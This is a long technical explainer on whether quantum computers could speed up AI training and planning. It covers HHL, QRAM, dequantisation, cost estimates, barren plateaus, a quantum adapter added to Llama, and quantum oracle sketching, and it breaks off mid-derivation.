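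The theorem has three important limits. First, it allows large polynomial speed-ups. With *T* = 10 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound on classical readings is above 10³⁴, which is too large to be useful in practice. A separate result that Hoefler and colleagues cite limits the speed-up to the fourth power for yes-or-no functions defined on every input. By the estimates of Babbush and colleagues, a fourth-power speed-up on a useful problem would be very valuable. They mention one that Matthew Hastings found for tensor principal component analysis, which looks for a hidden signal in a noisy multi-dimensional table of data. For yes-or-no functions defined on every input, the only known examples of fourth-power speed-ups are on functions that theorists constructed for the purpose.

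Second, it counts queries, whereas a real problem comes with a description that both kinds of computer can study.

Third, it covers only yes-or-no questions. As Blanc and colleagues point out, the corresponding statement for search problems is false. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a counterexample in 2022, in which the task is to find a list of strings that a random function maps to zero and that together form a codeword of a particular error-correcting code. A quantum computer can do this quickly, while a classical one needs exponentially many queries. The function has no structure, but the quantum algorithm depends on the code, which has a great deal. DQI grew out of Yamakawa and Zhandry's technique.

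### Do AI training and planning have such structure?

No known quantum search algorithm can use the structure in neural-network training. A small model with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible settings. Grover's algorithm, which gives a quadratic speed-up over blind search, would need about 2^(8 billion) queries to find the best one. Ordinary training doesn't search blindly. It reaches a good setting in perhaps a million steps, because at each step a program can calculate in which direction the error falls. To do much better than Grover's algorithm, somebody would have to find a hidden period, an easily decoded code or something comparable in the way a network's error depends on its weights, and nobody has done so yet. There are also proposals to speed up the linear algebra inside training, which don't depend on search.

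Planning is a more plausible use for quantum search, because a planner does have to choose among a vast number of sequences, but classical computers can still be faster. Suppose a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, which makes 10²⁰ possible plans. With a query time of 10 milliseconds, Grover's algorithm would take two and a half years. Ten thousand classical processors, each taking a nanosecond per test, would try every plan in about four months. Classical planners also avoid trying every plan by dropping a line of action as soon as it looks bad. In two-player games, the standard classical pruning method can, at best, reduce the number of positions searched to about its square root. Quantum computers can speed up some pruned searches too, but the general methods again give at most a quadratic gain and face the same break-even problem.

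Even these figures are too favourable to the quantum computer, because they assume a very simple test. An AI agent usually judges a plan by running a neural network. If this takes a trillion operations, one H100 GPU can do it in about a millisecond, but a quantum computer performing 5,700 operations a second would need more than five years for a single query.

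## Whether quantum computers could train large AI models faster

Training a large language model consists mostly of multiplying matrices. A program turns each token of the training text (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, multiplies the list by one matrix after another, and predicts the next token. The entries of the matrices are the model's weights. The program compares the prediction with the real token and works backwards to calculate how the error *L* would change if each weight θ changed slightly. It then uses gradient descent to update the weights, replacing each θ with θ − η·∂*L*/∂θ, where η is a small number called the learning rate.

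Training a large language model takes about six additions or multiplications per weight per token. Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026) note in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* that Meta's 65-billion-weight LLaMA model took 21 days to train on 2,048 GPUs. Quantum computers are badly suited to this work for two reasons. The text and weights are ordinary data, so they must be loaded into a quantum state. Training also has to produce a complete list of weights, but each run of a quantum computer yields only a few bits.

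The most direct approach would be to multiply the matrices on a quantum computer. In *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025) compare the usual classical method, which takes about *n*³ steps for two *n*-by-*n* matrices, with a quantum method that takes about *n*²/ε, where ε is the permitted error. They estimate that superconducting quantum computers have a speed disadvantage of 10¹³: a factor of a thousand for slower gates, a hundred for error correction, and a hundred million for the parallel processing that GPUs provide for the same money. Even with a very loose ε, the quantum method would be faster only for matrices more than 10¹³ entries wide. The corresponding width in Llama 3 405B, one of Meta's larger models, is below 17,000. For attention, the step in which a model compares every token with every other, the best quantum method they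 found reduces the *N*² steps for a text of *N* tokens to about *N*^1.5 under favourable conditions, so it would be faster only for texts longer than about 10²⁶ tokens.

### Solving linear equations with HHL

An exponential speed-up could overcome a handicap of 10¹³. Most hopes of one for machine learning go back to the HHL algorithm, which Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2008) published in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations*. It takes an *N* × *N* matrix *A* and a list *b* of *N* numbers, and its task is to find the list *x* for which *Ax* = *b*. It encodes the numbers in *b* as the amplitudes of about log₂*N* qubits, so a million numbers fit into 20 qubits.

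A matrix of the kind HHL handles has *N* special directions, its eigenvectors, along which it only stretches or shrinks a vector, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue. To solve the equations, one can split *b* into its parts along these directions and divide each part by its λ. HHL does this to all the parts at once:

1. Load *b* as a quantum state.
2. Let the state evolve under *A* for a superposition of different times. Each part acquires a phase that turns at a rate set by its λ, and a Fourier transform converts the phase into an estimate of λ in a second register.
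3. Rotate an extra qubit so that its amplitude for the value 1 is proportional to 1/λ.
4. Reverse step 2 to erase the estimates, and measure the extra qubit. If it gives 1, the remaining qubits hold a state proportional to *x*. If not, start again.

Suppose *b* has parts 0.6 and 0.8 along two eigenvectors with eigenvalues 1 and 1/2. The solution then has parts 0.6 and 1.6. Step 3 can give these parts amplitudes of 0.3 and 0.8, which are in the same ratio, and the measurement succeeds with probability 0.3² + 0.8² = 0.73. Success becomes less likely as the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, called the condition number κ, grows.

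If each row of *A* has at most *s* nonzero entries, HHL takes about log(*N*)·*s*²κ²/ε steps. Conjugate gradient, a standard classical method, takes about *N*·*s*·√κ·log(1/ε) when all the eigenvalues are positive. HHL therefore scales exponentially better in *N* but worse in *s*, κ and ε. *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence on precision* (Childs, Kothari and Somma, 2015) removed most of the disadvantage in ε. By 2022, other researchers had a solver that takes roughly *s*κ·log(*N*/ε) steps, up to further logarithmic factors.

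The output is a quantum state, not a list of numbers, but one can still use it to answer some questions about the whole solution. *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) gives the example of a system in which every unknown is either 1 or −1. One can use the state to estimate what fraction of the unknowns are −1.

### A system with a million unknowns

Take *N* = 1,000,000, with ten nonzero entries per row, κ = 10 and ε = 0.01. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the totals are rough estimates.

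| Method | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient (classical) | 1.5 × 10⁸ | every unknown |
| Original HHL, one run | 2 × 10⁷ | one measurement |
| Newer quantum solver, one run | 2,700 | one measurement |
| Newer solver, loading *b* from an ordinary list, one run | 10⁶ | one measurement |
| The same, repeated to read out every unknown | at least 10¹² | every unknown |

The newer solver is more than 50,000 times faster than the classical method only if we count a single run and ignore loading the input. If *b* is an arbitrary list, writing it into the qubits takes about a million steps, and every run has to repeat this because measurement destroys the state. Reading out all the unknowns takes at least *N* runs, as Harrow and colleagues acknowledge. Even without counting the loading steps, that comes to 2.7 × 10⁹ steps, or 18 times the classical total. These figures also apply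 only if a formula supplies the entries of *A*. If those entries are arbitrary too, each look-up has to work through a table of ten million numbers, and a single run takes on the order of 10¹⁰ steps.

HHL therefore helps only when the data can be generated from a short description, the matrix is sparse and well-conditioned, and the user wants a summary of the solution. When Aaronson wrote *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, the only application he knew of that anyone had worked out from start to finish was calculating how smooth objects scatter radio waves. Even for that restricted problem, nobody could rule out an equally fast classical method.

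### Quantum random access memory

Quantum random access memory (QRAM) is the usual proposal for loading data faster. It holds a table of data and can look up many addresses in superposition, writing each entry next to its address. In the best-known design, switches form a binary tree with the data at the ends of the branches. For a table of a million entries, a query passes through only 20 levels of switches, so loading would take very little time.

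Each query is fast but takes a lot of work. An ordinary memory sends a signal down one path to one address, but a superposition of addresses travels down every path, so all million or so switches have to act on each query. *QRAM* (Jaques and Rattew, 2023), a survey of the field, points out that in present designs each of these actions depends on something external, such as a laser pulse or a processor that decodes errors. A QRAM with *N* entries therefore needs a number of classical processors proportional to *N*, and those processors could solve the equations themselves.

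In the example above, the matrix has ten million nonzero entries. With one processor per entry, multiplying the matrix by a vector takes a few dozen rounds. Conjugate gradient needs about 15 such multiplications, so it would finish in several hundred rounds and return every unknown. Jaques and Rattew prove that, for a large class of linear-algebra problems, a quantum algorithm needs at least as many queries, up to a constant factor, as the classical one needs matrix multiplications. With one processor per nonzero entry, both take about the same time. They found one exception, for sparse matrices that are too large for the processors to share a memory but small enough that signal delays don't matter. For these matrices, a quantum computer might keep an advantage of up to about the square root of the number of nonzero entries.

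The objection would fail for a "passive" QRAM, in which a query runs through the switches without any outside energy or control, like a ball rolling through a maze. But a passive device can't correct its own errors, so its parts would have to be almost perfect, and even closer to perfect in a larger memory. Jaques and Rattew found no proposal that met all the requirements. *From Bits to Qubits*, a September 2026 review of data loading, still made the same argument about the resources required.

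Some algorithms for factoring and chemistry need only small QRAMs, with tables of 2¹⁵ to 2²⁵ bits, so it is acceptable for the resources required to grow in proportion to the table's size. The text used to train a leading language model is millions of times larger. Chik (2026) reported a demonstration of QRAM at Zhejiang University in *China debuts world's first superfast quantum memory enabling practical computing*. This is progress, but the objection to QRAM is about how the required resources grow with size, which only much larger devices could test. Quantum oracle sketching, a newer method, avoids storing the table by building the quantum operation from a stream of samples.

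### How Tang dequantised recommendation systems

Cheap QRAM would not guarantee an exponential speed-up either. In 2019, Ewin Tang published a classical algorithm that nearly matched a well-known quantum one for recommending products to customers. Storing data in QRAM takes at least one step per entry. With a similar amount of preparation, a classical computer can build a table from which it draws entries at random, each with probability proportional to the square of its value. Measuring the quantum state that encodes the data would give entries with the same probabilities.

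Such samples let a program estimate the inner product of two long lists from relatively few entries. Suppose *u* and *v* are lists of *n* numbers, each scaled so that its squares add up to 1. Their inner product is the sum of all the products *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ. The program repeatedly draws an index *i* with probability *u*ᵢ² and records *v*ᵢ/*u*ᵢ. The average of the recorded values tends to the sum of *u*ᵢ² × *v*ᵢ/*u*ᵢ, which is the inner product. The variance of these values is at most 1, so about 1/ε² draws give an error of around ε. An error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 draws, whether the lists have a million entries or a trillion. A quantum computer needs about 1/ε steps for the same estimate, so its advantage is quadratic, not exponential.

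Tang's algorithm applies this kind of sampling to whole matrices. It works when the matrix has low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns account for nearly all of it, as a few kinds of taste might account for most customers' choices. A small sample of rows and columns then represents the whole matrix. Tang and others later dequantised several more algorithms, including quantum principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary (Leykam, 2021, *a setback for quantum machine learning*).

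Several quantum algorithms still have an exponential advantage over known classical methods. One is HHL, when applied to sparse matrices of high rank. Harrow and colleagues proved that any quantum computation can be rewritten as a linear system of this type, so a classical method that solved all such systems as quickly could also simulate every quantum computer. Comparing one list with the Fourier transform of another is also exponentially faster on a quantum computer for suitably random lists, because each entry of the transform depends on the whole list being transformed, and a few samples of that list reveal little about the transform.

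Even where dequantisation works, a polynomial gap remains. To apply a polynomial of degree *k* to a matrix, the quantum method needs about *k* queries, while the number of steps in the leading classical methods grows as *k*⁹. According to Jaques and Rattew, many quantum algorithms keep at least a fourth-power advantage over their dequantised versions, which might matter in practice. But that advantage depends on QRAM that needs few resources per query, and it disappears if every query needs active control.

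### The best case for faster training

The strongest proposal for training ordinary neural networks on a quantum computer is in *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2024). It turns gradient descent into a system of linear equations and solves it with a variant of HHL. For *T* training steps, the running time grows in proportion to *T* or *T*², but only as a power of the logarithm of the number of weights.

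Gradient descent isn't linear, but a technique called Carleman linearisation can approximate it with linear equations. Suppose a single weight *u* changes at each step by −0.1*u* + 0.01*u*². This rule is linear if *u*² is treated as a separate variable. The change in *u*² is then roughly −0.2*u*² + 0.02*u*³, which brings in *u*³ as a third variable, and so on. The series has to be cut off somewhere, which introduces an error. A million weights have about 10¹² products of two weights and 10¹⁸ of three. If the series stops at the third power, a training run of 100 steps gives about 10²⁰ equations. No classical computer could store the solution, but it fits into the amplitudes of 67 qubits.

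The method works only under strict conditions. The network must be sparse, with few nonzero weights and few terms in each weight's update, so that loading and reading out stay efficient. The learning rate must be small. Training must also be dissipative, meaning that errors from the cut-off shrink from step to step instead of growing. This requires the loss to curve upwards in almost every direction, like a bowl.

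Liu and colleagues used classical computers to test the conditions on an image-recognition network with 7 million weights. After ordinary training, they pruned all but the largest 10% of the weights and continued training. Their measure of the error fell at first but later grew exponentially. They therefore propose reading the weights out of the quantum computer and loading them back in every 100 steps, which loses some accuracy each time. For a network with 103 million weights, they checked only the curvature just after pruning, and it looked similar. The quantum gain would therefore come in short bursts during the early steps after pruning, and ordinary training would have to come first.

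They also argue that their method will resist dequantisation, because a fast classical algorithm for all equations of this kind could also simulate any quantum computer quickly. That is good evidence about the hardest cases, but it doesn't rule out a fast classical method for the equations that neural networks produce.

*Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Robust Training* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to adversarial training, in which a developer repeatedly looks for inputs that fool the model and trains it to resist them. The speed-up relies on similar assumptions about stability, sparsity and readout, and the numerical test used a model with 60 trainable weights.

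### What the full procedure would cost

Wolf and colleagues calculated the computing resources needed for the whole procedure that Liu and colleagues proposed, for 100 training steps and a model with only 100 nonzero weights. The table gives the size at which the quantum method would match a classical processor. The first two comparisons are with a classical solver for the same linear equations, and the last is with ordinary gradient descent.

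| Included in the comparison | Total weights in the model | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations | 10³ | 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years) |
| Also loading the input and reading out the weights | 10⁶ | 10¹⁹ seconds (about 300 billion years) |
| The whole training procedure | 10²¹ | over 10²⁰ seconds (about 3 trillion years) |

Most of the increase between the first two rows comes from readout. Recovering *r* nonzero weights with error ε takes about *r*³/ε² runs, which is 10¹⁰ runs for 100 weights at an error of 0.01. If a tenth of the model's weights are nonzero, the quantum method never catches up with classical training. Liu and colleagues kept a tenth of the weights in their tests. For their smaller network, that is 700,000 weights, which would take more than 10²¹ runs to recover at the same error.

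The last row includes the time a classical computer takes to calculate the gradient that goes into the equations. This has to happen before the quantum computer can start, and for a general network it takes time proportional to the number of weights, however good the readout becomes. Ordinary training calculates a gradient at each of the 100 steps, and the quantum method needs only one, so it could speed up those steps by a factor of about 100 at most, regardless of the model's size.

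Some of the estimate's assumptions favour classical computers, and others favour quantum ones. Wolf and colleagues used an older type of quantum solver because it was the only one with a published estimate of its error-correction costs. A newer one might be several hundred thousand times faster, judging by the scaling formulas. But they also compared it with a processor performing only 10⁹ operations a second, about a million times slower than one H100 GPU, and assumed that the quantum computer could perform a gate every 10 nanoseconds with an unlimited supply of magic states. These corrections roughly cancel. The estimated crossover of 10²¹ weights is more than 500 million times the rumoured size of GPT-4, so it could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude and still lie far beyond any existing model.

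Gundlach and colleagues are "highly skeptical" of exponential speed-ups in training. They describe another proposal for training very wide networks, whose running time would grow with the logarithm of the number of training examples, but it needs QRAM and produces the trained network's answers, not its weights. They see more promise in using quantum computers to sort training data into clusters, which helps developers discard duplicates. The speed-up might be exponential in the number of data points if the data fall into clear clusters and cheap QRAM exists.

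### Training GPT-4 in an afternoon

David Wakeham made a much more optimistic estimate in a 2024 blog post for PennyLane, a library of quantum software. He estimated that a quantum computer with a quadratic speed-up could train GPT-4 in about three hours, whereas OpenAI had needed three months and 25,000 GPUs. He started from rumours that GPT-4 has 1.76 trillion weights and was trained on 13 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, that gives 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. A quadratic speed-up reduces this to its square root, 1.2 × 10¹³ steps, which would take 12,000 seconds at a billion steps a second.

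The arithmetic is correct, but a billion steps a second is a rough physical limit for a superconducting machine without noise. PennyLane puts the actual speed of IBM's machines at about 1,500 layers of operations a second. At that rate, the same training run would take 250 years. It would cost about $12 billion at IBM's price of $1.60 a second, compared with the roughly $100 million OpenAI spent. These estimates still count each multiplication as one step, although a 16-bit multiplication takes hundreds of elementary logic operations.

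The assumption of a quadratic speed-up is a bigger problem. Wakeham simply assumed one "like the one associated with Grover's search". Grover's algorithm can search N candidates in about √N steps, but the 10²⁶ operations are steps in one long calculation, in which each update starts from the weights that the previous update produced. Nobody has found a quantum algorithm that reduces the number of steps in gradient descent to its square root.

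Even with such an algorithm, the gain would be doubtful. With the handicap of 10¹³ that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a quadratic speed-up breaks even at 10²⁶ steps, so for a model like GPT-4 the quantum computer would do about as well as GPUs costing the same. It would have the advantage for larger models if GPUs stopped improving.

Wakeham also pointed out that language models represent each token by about 10,000 numbers, and that most designs for a quantum version need at least one error-corrected qubit for each number. He thought it would take about 20 years to build a computer with that many qubits. IBM's planned Starling computer would have 200. More compact encodings exist but lose accuracy, and he recommended working on them before looking for speed-ups.

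### Lu's statement and the case against it

On 10 September 2026, Chao-Yang Lu, a physicist at the University of Science and Technology of China, told a technology conference in Shanghai that quantum computing is not a "super GPU". He said scientists have no generally accepted quantum algorithm that demonstrably speeds up the training of large models under practical conditions (Zhao, 2026, *陆朝阳：量子计算不是一台“加速一切”的超级机器* ["Lu Chaoyang: quantum computing is not a super-machine that 'accelerates everything'"]). Lu builds quantum computers and directs the university's research institute in Shanghai, so he had little to gain from playing the technology down.

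ChinaTechNews' *Top Chinese Physicist Cautions Against Quantum Computing Hype for AI Models* (2026), which spells his name Lu Zhaoyang, suggested that such statements might be meant to help hide Chinese progress in code-breaking. It offered no evidence, and in the same speech Lu had named code-breaking as the application to take most seriously. His view of AI training also agrees with independent findings by researchers in the United States and Germany.

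The scientific disagreement is about the prospects for faster training. Liu and colleagues wrote that training classical neural networks may be a main application of quantum computers. Their theorem is valid, and it doesn't contradict Lu, who spoke of practical conditions. In *Before we start on quantum*, Aaronson still lists the HHL algorithm among the known sources of very large speed-ups, but he describes achieving end-to-end gains on tasks without an oracle as the field's central challenge.

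Gundlach and colleagues suggest that working quantum computers might lead to better algorithms, because researchers could test ideas that they can't analyse on paper. Much of modern machine learning developed this way. Quantum hardware would cause a sudden jump in AI training speed only if somebody discovered such an algorithm, and company roadmaps for more and better qubits don't indicate when, or whether, that will happen.

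## What quantum devices can learn, in theory and in experiments

A quantum computer that trained an ordinary neural network would have to read out millions or billions of weights. Some researchers avoid this by making the model itself a quantum circuit, with adjustable settings that a classical computer chooses and stores. Others use a few qubits as a compact memory for a stream of data. Both approaches have led to proofs of an advantage over classical models. In May 2026, a company ran small quantum circuits inside a large language model.

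### How a quantum circuit learns

In a variational quantum circuit, some gates rotate a qubit by an adjustable angle, and training changes these angles as it would change a neural network's weights. The smallest example has one qubit, which starts in state 0. The circuit rotates it by an angle *x*, which encodes the input, and then by an adjustable angle θ. A measurement gives 1 with probability sin²((*x*+θ)/2). A classical program runs the circuit many times to estimate this probability, compares it with the desired answer and changes θ to reduce the error.

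To find out which way to change θ, the program can use the parameter-shift rule. If *f*(θ) is the probability, its slope is exactly

(*f*(θ + π/2) − *f*(θ − π/2)) / 2,

so the program only has to run the same circuit at two other angles. But each adjustable angle needs its own pair of settings, and each setting needs thousands of runs to give an accurate probability. A circuit with a million angles would take two million settings per update, or 2 × 10¹⁰ runs at 10,000 runs each. An ordinary network gets the slopes for all its weights from one backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction itself.

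### Barren plateaus

The slopes may also be too small to measure. Suppose a circuit rotates each of *n* qubits by its own angle, and the score is the probability of measuring 0 on all of them. The score is then the product of *n* factors of the form cos²(θ/2). Each factor averages 1/2 when the angles are random, so the score averages 2^−*n*. The slope for any one angle has an average size of about 0.64 × 2^−*n*. With 10 qubits that is 0.0006, which is measurable. With 50 it is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, and a developer would need on the order of 10¹⁵ runs to measure 0 on every qubit even once.

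Researchers call such a landscape a barren plateau. McClean and colleagues showed in 2018 that deep circuits with random settings normally have one. The state of such a circuit spreads over 2^*n* amplitudes, so changing one angle has almost no effect on anything the developer can measure. Later studies found that hardware noise can also flatten the landscape, and that many circuits have large numbers of poor local optima where training gets stuck.

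The problem in the small example is easy to fix. If the score is instead the average, over the qubits, of the probability of measuring 0, the slope has an average size of 1/(π*n*), or about 0.006 for 50 qubits, which is large enough to measure. But each qubit then contributes separately to the score, so a laptop can calculate the contributions one by one and the quantum computer is unnecessary.

Cerezo and colleagues argued in *Nature Communications* in 2025 that the same thing often happens in realistic circuits. Designers avoid barren plateaus by restricting the circuit, for example by keeping it shallow or building in symmetries. In the cases Cerezo and colleagues examined, the restriction confines the relevant part of the calculation to a space that grows only polynomially with the number of qubits. A classical program can then simulate that part alone, though it sometimes needs initial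 measurements from a quantum device. Cerezo and colleagues based their argument on known designs and did not prove it for every possible circuit. A circuit that starts close to a good solution might be an exception.

*The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026), a review by Google researchers, accepts that there may be a trade-off between ease of training and quantum advantage. It also cites a counterexample from 2025, in which Huang and colleagues proved and demonstrated an advantage for trainable circuits that generate samples. However, *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the 2025 work, lists that result among those that rely on "highly contrived problems".

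### Comparisons with classical models

In 2024 Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, then at the quantum-computing company Xanadu, published the best-known comparison of quantum and classical models. They tested twelve popular quantum models on 160 small data sets, where the task was to sort items into two classes. Standard classical models did better overall. When the team removed the entangling gates, which link the qubits and make a circuit hard to simulate, many of the quantum models did as well or better. The circuits had to be small enough to simulate, so the study could not rule out a quantum advantage at larger sizes. But it gave later researchers two useful controls: a well-tuned classical model, and the same quantum model without entanglement.

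Later results on ordinary data have been similar. In *Quantum Computing for Network Security Classification* (2026), simulated quantum kernels, which use circuits to measure how similar two inputs are, performed about as well as classical kernels. Tomašev and colleagues recommend working instead on quantum data, meaning unmeasured quantum states from an experiment. For some such tasks, researchers have proved exponential advantages that no amount of classical computation can overcome. Those proofs matter to physicists who study quantum systems, but they don't apply to text and images, which are already classical data.

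Anschuetz and Gao proved a stronger result for classical data in *Arbitrary Polynomial Separations in Trainable Quantum Machine Learning*, published in the journal *Quantum* in January 2026. They constructed quantum models that train efficiently and need much less memory than any classical neural network on a particular sequence-modelling task. The proof covers transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and needs no unproved assumptions. The memory gap is polynomial, and its power can be any constant. If the power is 3, for example, a quantum model with 100 units of memory matches a classical one with about a million. They aimed for a polynomial gap because models with an exponential one are believed to take exponentially long to train.

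The advantage comes from contextuality, which means that a measurement's result can't be fixed in advance regardless of which other measurements accompany it. In an example by the physicist David Mermin, nine measurements on two qubits form a three-by-three grid, and each gives +1 or −1. According to quantum mechanics, the results in every row multiply to +1, as do those in the first two columns, but those in the third column multiply to −1. No fixed set of values can do this, because the product of all nine would be +1 by rows and −1 by columns. A classical model that imitates such measurements therefore needs extra memory to keep track of which ones are made together.

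Anschuetz and Gao compare contextuality to ambiguity in language, where a word's meaning depends on the words around it. They suggest that quantum models might suit data with this property. The idea is reasonable to test, but the proof doesn't extend to ordinary text, and Zhao and colleagues also consider this task contrived.

### Quantum circuits inside Llama

In *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* (2026), Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues at the Spanish company Multiverse Computing added a small component to Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model with eight billion weights. They ran that component on a 156-qubit IBM quantum computer.

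At each step, this model represents a token as 4,096 numbers called activations. The team inserted an adapter, a small trainable addition to a finished model, in front of one matrix in the seventh attention layer. The adapter divides the activations into 1,024 groups of four and applies a rotation to each group. A rotation of four numbers has six free parameters, so the adapter has 6,144 in all. The team trained these parameters on classical computers and left Llama's weights unchanged.

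Each group of four activations fits into two qubits, which have four amplitudes. Suppose the activations in a group are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Dividing them by their length as a vector, 2, gives amplitudes of 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. If the rotation changes these to 0.7, −0.5, 0.1 and −0.5, the four results turn up in about 49%, 25%, 1% and 25% of measurements. The program takes the square roots of these fractions and multiplies them by 2, which gives 1.4, 1, 0.2 and 1. Measurement loses the signs, so the program copies them from the input and gets 1.4, −1, 0.2 and −1. It would have got the same answer if the rotation had produced −0.1 instead of 0.1.

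The main result is lower perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to choosing among eight equally likely words.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Added parameters | Perplexity | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | none | 8.877 | |
| Adapter with two-qubit rotations | 6,144 | 8.752 | 1.4% |
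| The same, with simulated hardware noise | 6,144 | 8.759 | 1.3% |
| One rotation of all 4,096 activations, signs copied | 8.4 million | 8.618 | 2.9% |
| Unrestricted matrix in the same place | 16.8 million | 8.585 | 3.3% |

Multiverse Computing's *Talking to a Quantum Computer* (2026) states that the company achieved the 1.4% improvement "with the entire adapter computation executed on the QPU" (the quantum processor). The research paper contradicts this in its methods section, which says that calculating perplexity on quantum hardware would have required too many resources and gives 8.752 as the value without noise. The caption of one table suggests that the IBM machine produced the results, but the figure almost certainly comes from a classical calculation.

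The team generated individual answers on the quantum computer. The machine processed 64 groups at a time on 128 qubits and measured each circuit 8,192 times. The first token took 3 minutes and 6 seconds, and a whole sequence of about 83 tokens took 4 hours and 24 minutes. On a classical computer, the same rotations take about 16,000 multiplications per token, compared with about eight billion for the rest of the model.

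With the adapter, Llama correctly answered two questions that the original model got wrong, one on planetary rings and one on gene flow. Both came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. When the team repeated the planetary rings question 20 times with randomness set low, the modified model was right 90% of the time and the original 25%. The effect on these two questions is real, but the team chose them because the adapter had helped. Over the whole test, the model scored 69.5% with the adapter and 69.3% without it, so the adapter must have made almost as many right answers wrong as it made wrong answers right.

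In a Live Science article, Aizpurua explains that the adapter is something "which we train classically and then implement in quantum hardware". The article's headline, *Scientists trained an AI model using an IBM quantum computer*, gives the impression that the quantum computer did the training.

### Would a classical adapter do as well?

A classical adapter of equal size did exactly as well in the most direct sense, because the 1.4% improvement comes from 6,144 parameters that the team trained and evaluated classically. A GPU applies the same rotations faster and without measurement noise. Aizpurua and colleagues say that a classical computer can simulate the circuits and that they used the quantum machine to show feasibility. Multiverse Computing also disclaims any computational advantage.

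The team didn't compare rotations with the standard kind of adapter, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing one. For the matrix in question, the smallest LoRA adapter would have 4,096 + 1,024 = 5,120 parameters, slightly fewer than the rotations. The team argues that the comparison would favour rotations, because even an unrestricted matrix with 2,730 times as many parameters improved perplexity by only 3.3%. But 3.3% is only a rough ceiling for LoRA at this point in the model, and a small LoRA adapter might improve perplexity by 0.5% or 2.5%. In addition, English Wikipedia made up 22% of the training text, and the perplexity test consists of Wikipedia articles, so any adapter trained on this text might have improved the score somewhat.

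The team argues that quantum hardware would help with larger rotations. A circuit of 200 layers on ten qubits has about 2,000 adjustable angles, while a general rotation of the same 1,024 amplitudes has about 524,000 parameters. The circuit is therefore a compressed description of a large rotation, but a classical computer can use the same description. All 4,096 of Llama's activations fit into the amplitudes of 12 qubits, and simulating 200 layers of two-qubit gates on 12 qubits takes roughly 20 million multiplications, about 0.25% of what Llama already needs per token. Much larger models would need only a few more qubits, so an adapter of this design never becomes large enough to be difficult for a classical computer to simulate.

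Larger rotations also do worse on quantum hardware. The team tested them on SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million weights, after compressing it and partly repairing it with adapters. With the largest rotations, perplexity was 27.97 when the program kept the true signs and 29.94 when it copied them from the input, as it must after a quantum measurement. Simulated noise did far more damage, raising perplexity from about 34 to 1,189 with three-qubit rotations and to more than two million with four-qubit ones. Error correction could remove the noise, but a classical computer would still do the same job with fewer resources.

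### Building an oracle from a stream of samples

Quantum oracle sketching, which Zhao and colleagues published in April 2026, is a more serious candidate for a quantum advantage in machine learning. It lets a quantum algorithm look up data in superposition without QRAM by building the oracle from ordinary samples that arrive one at a time. Most of the seven researchers work for Google or the quantum company Oratomic.

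Take a list of *N* entries, each labelled 0 or 1. The algorithm needs an operation that flips the sign of the amplitude on every entry labelled 1, as in Grover's search. A sign flip is a rotation of the amplitude's phase by π, or half a turn, and sketching divides it into many small rotations:

1. Draw an entry at random and read its label.
2. If the label is 1, rotate the phase of that entry's amplitude by π*N*/*M*, where *M* is the total number of samples. Leave all other amplitudes alone.
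3. Discard the sample and draw the next one.

With *N* entries and *M* samples, each entry turns up about *M*/*N* times, so the rotations for an entry labelled 1 add up to about π. With a thousand entries and a million samples, each rotation is π/1000, and a typical entry turns up 1,000 times, give or take 32, so the total angle is off by about 3%. Each update affects only one entry, so errors on different entries don't build on one another and scramble the quantum state, as random updates normally would. The error of the averaged operation is roughly proportional to *N*/*M*.

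An algorithm that queries the oracle *Q* times has to build it afresh each time. To keep the total error below ε, each query may contribute only ε/*Q*, which takes about *NQ*/ε samples. The whole algorithm then needs about

*NQ*²/ε

samples, and Zhao and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this dependence on *Q*. For a million entries, 100 queries and an error of 0.1, that is about 10¹¹ samples, or 100,000 for every entry in the list. The quantum computer never has to store them, however. It holds only the evolving state, in which 20 qubits are enough to address a million entries.

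### What Zhao and colleagues proved

One of their theorems is about sorting items into two classes. For film reviews, a linear classifier gives every word a weight and predicts a favourable review if the weights of its words add up to more than zero. The version in the theorem chooses the weights *w* that minimise

‖*Xw* − *y*‖² + λ‖*w*‖²,

where *X* records which words occur in which reviews, *y* holds the known labels, and λ discourages large weights. With *N* reviews and *D* different words, a quantum computer can classify a new review after roughly *N* samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and its size grows only as a power of log *D*. A classical machine with memory proportional to *D*^0.99 cannot do this from the same number of samples.

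Another theorem gives the same kind of gap for dimension reduction, which summarises each item by its position along the direction in which the data vary most. Biologists use this to help separate cell types by which genes are active. If the data keep changing while the underlying rule stays roughly the same, a classical machine without enough memory needs more than polynomially many samples for either task.

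The classical limit follows from counting bits. Zhao and colleagues constructed a problem in which every useful piece of information is scattered over a block of *N* noisy samples, so a machine has to carry what it has learned from one block to the next. With *S* bits of memory, it can carry at most *S* bits across each boundary. A stream of *M* samples has about *M*/*N* boundaries, so the machine can collect at most about *SM*/*N* useful bits. If a classical algorithm needs *Q*_C queries to solve the problem, then *SM*/*N* must be at least about *Q*_C. Allowing the classical machine the *NQ*² samples that the quantum computer uses gives

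*S* ≥ *Q*_C/*Q*²,

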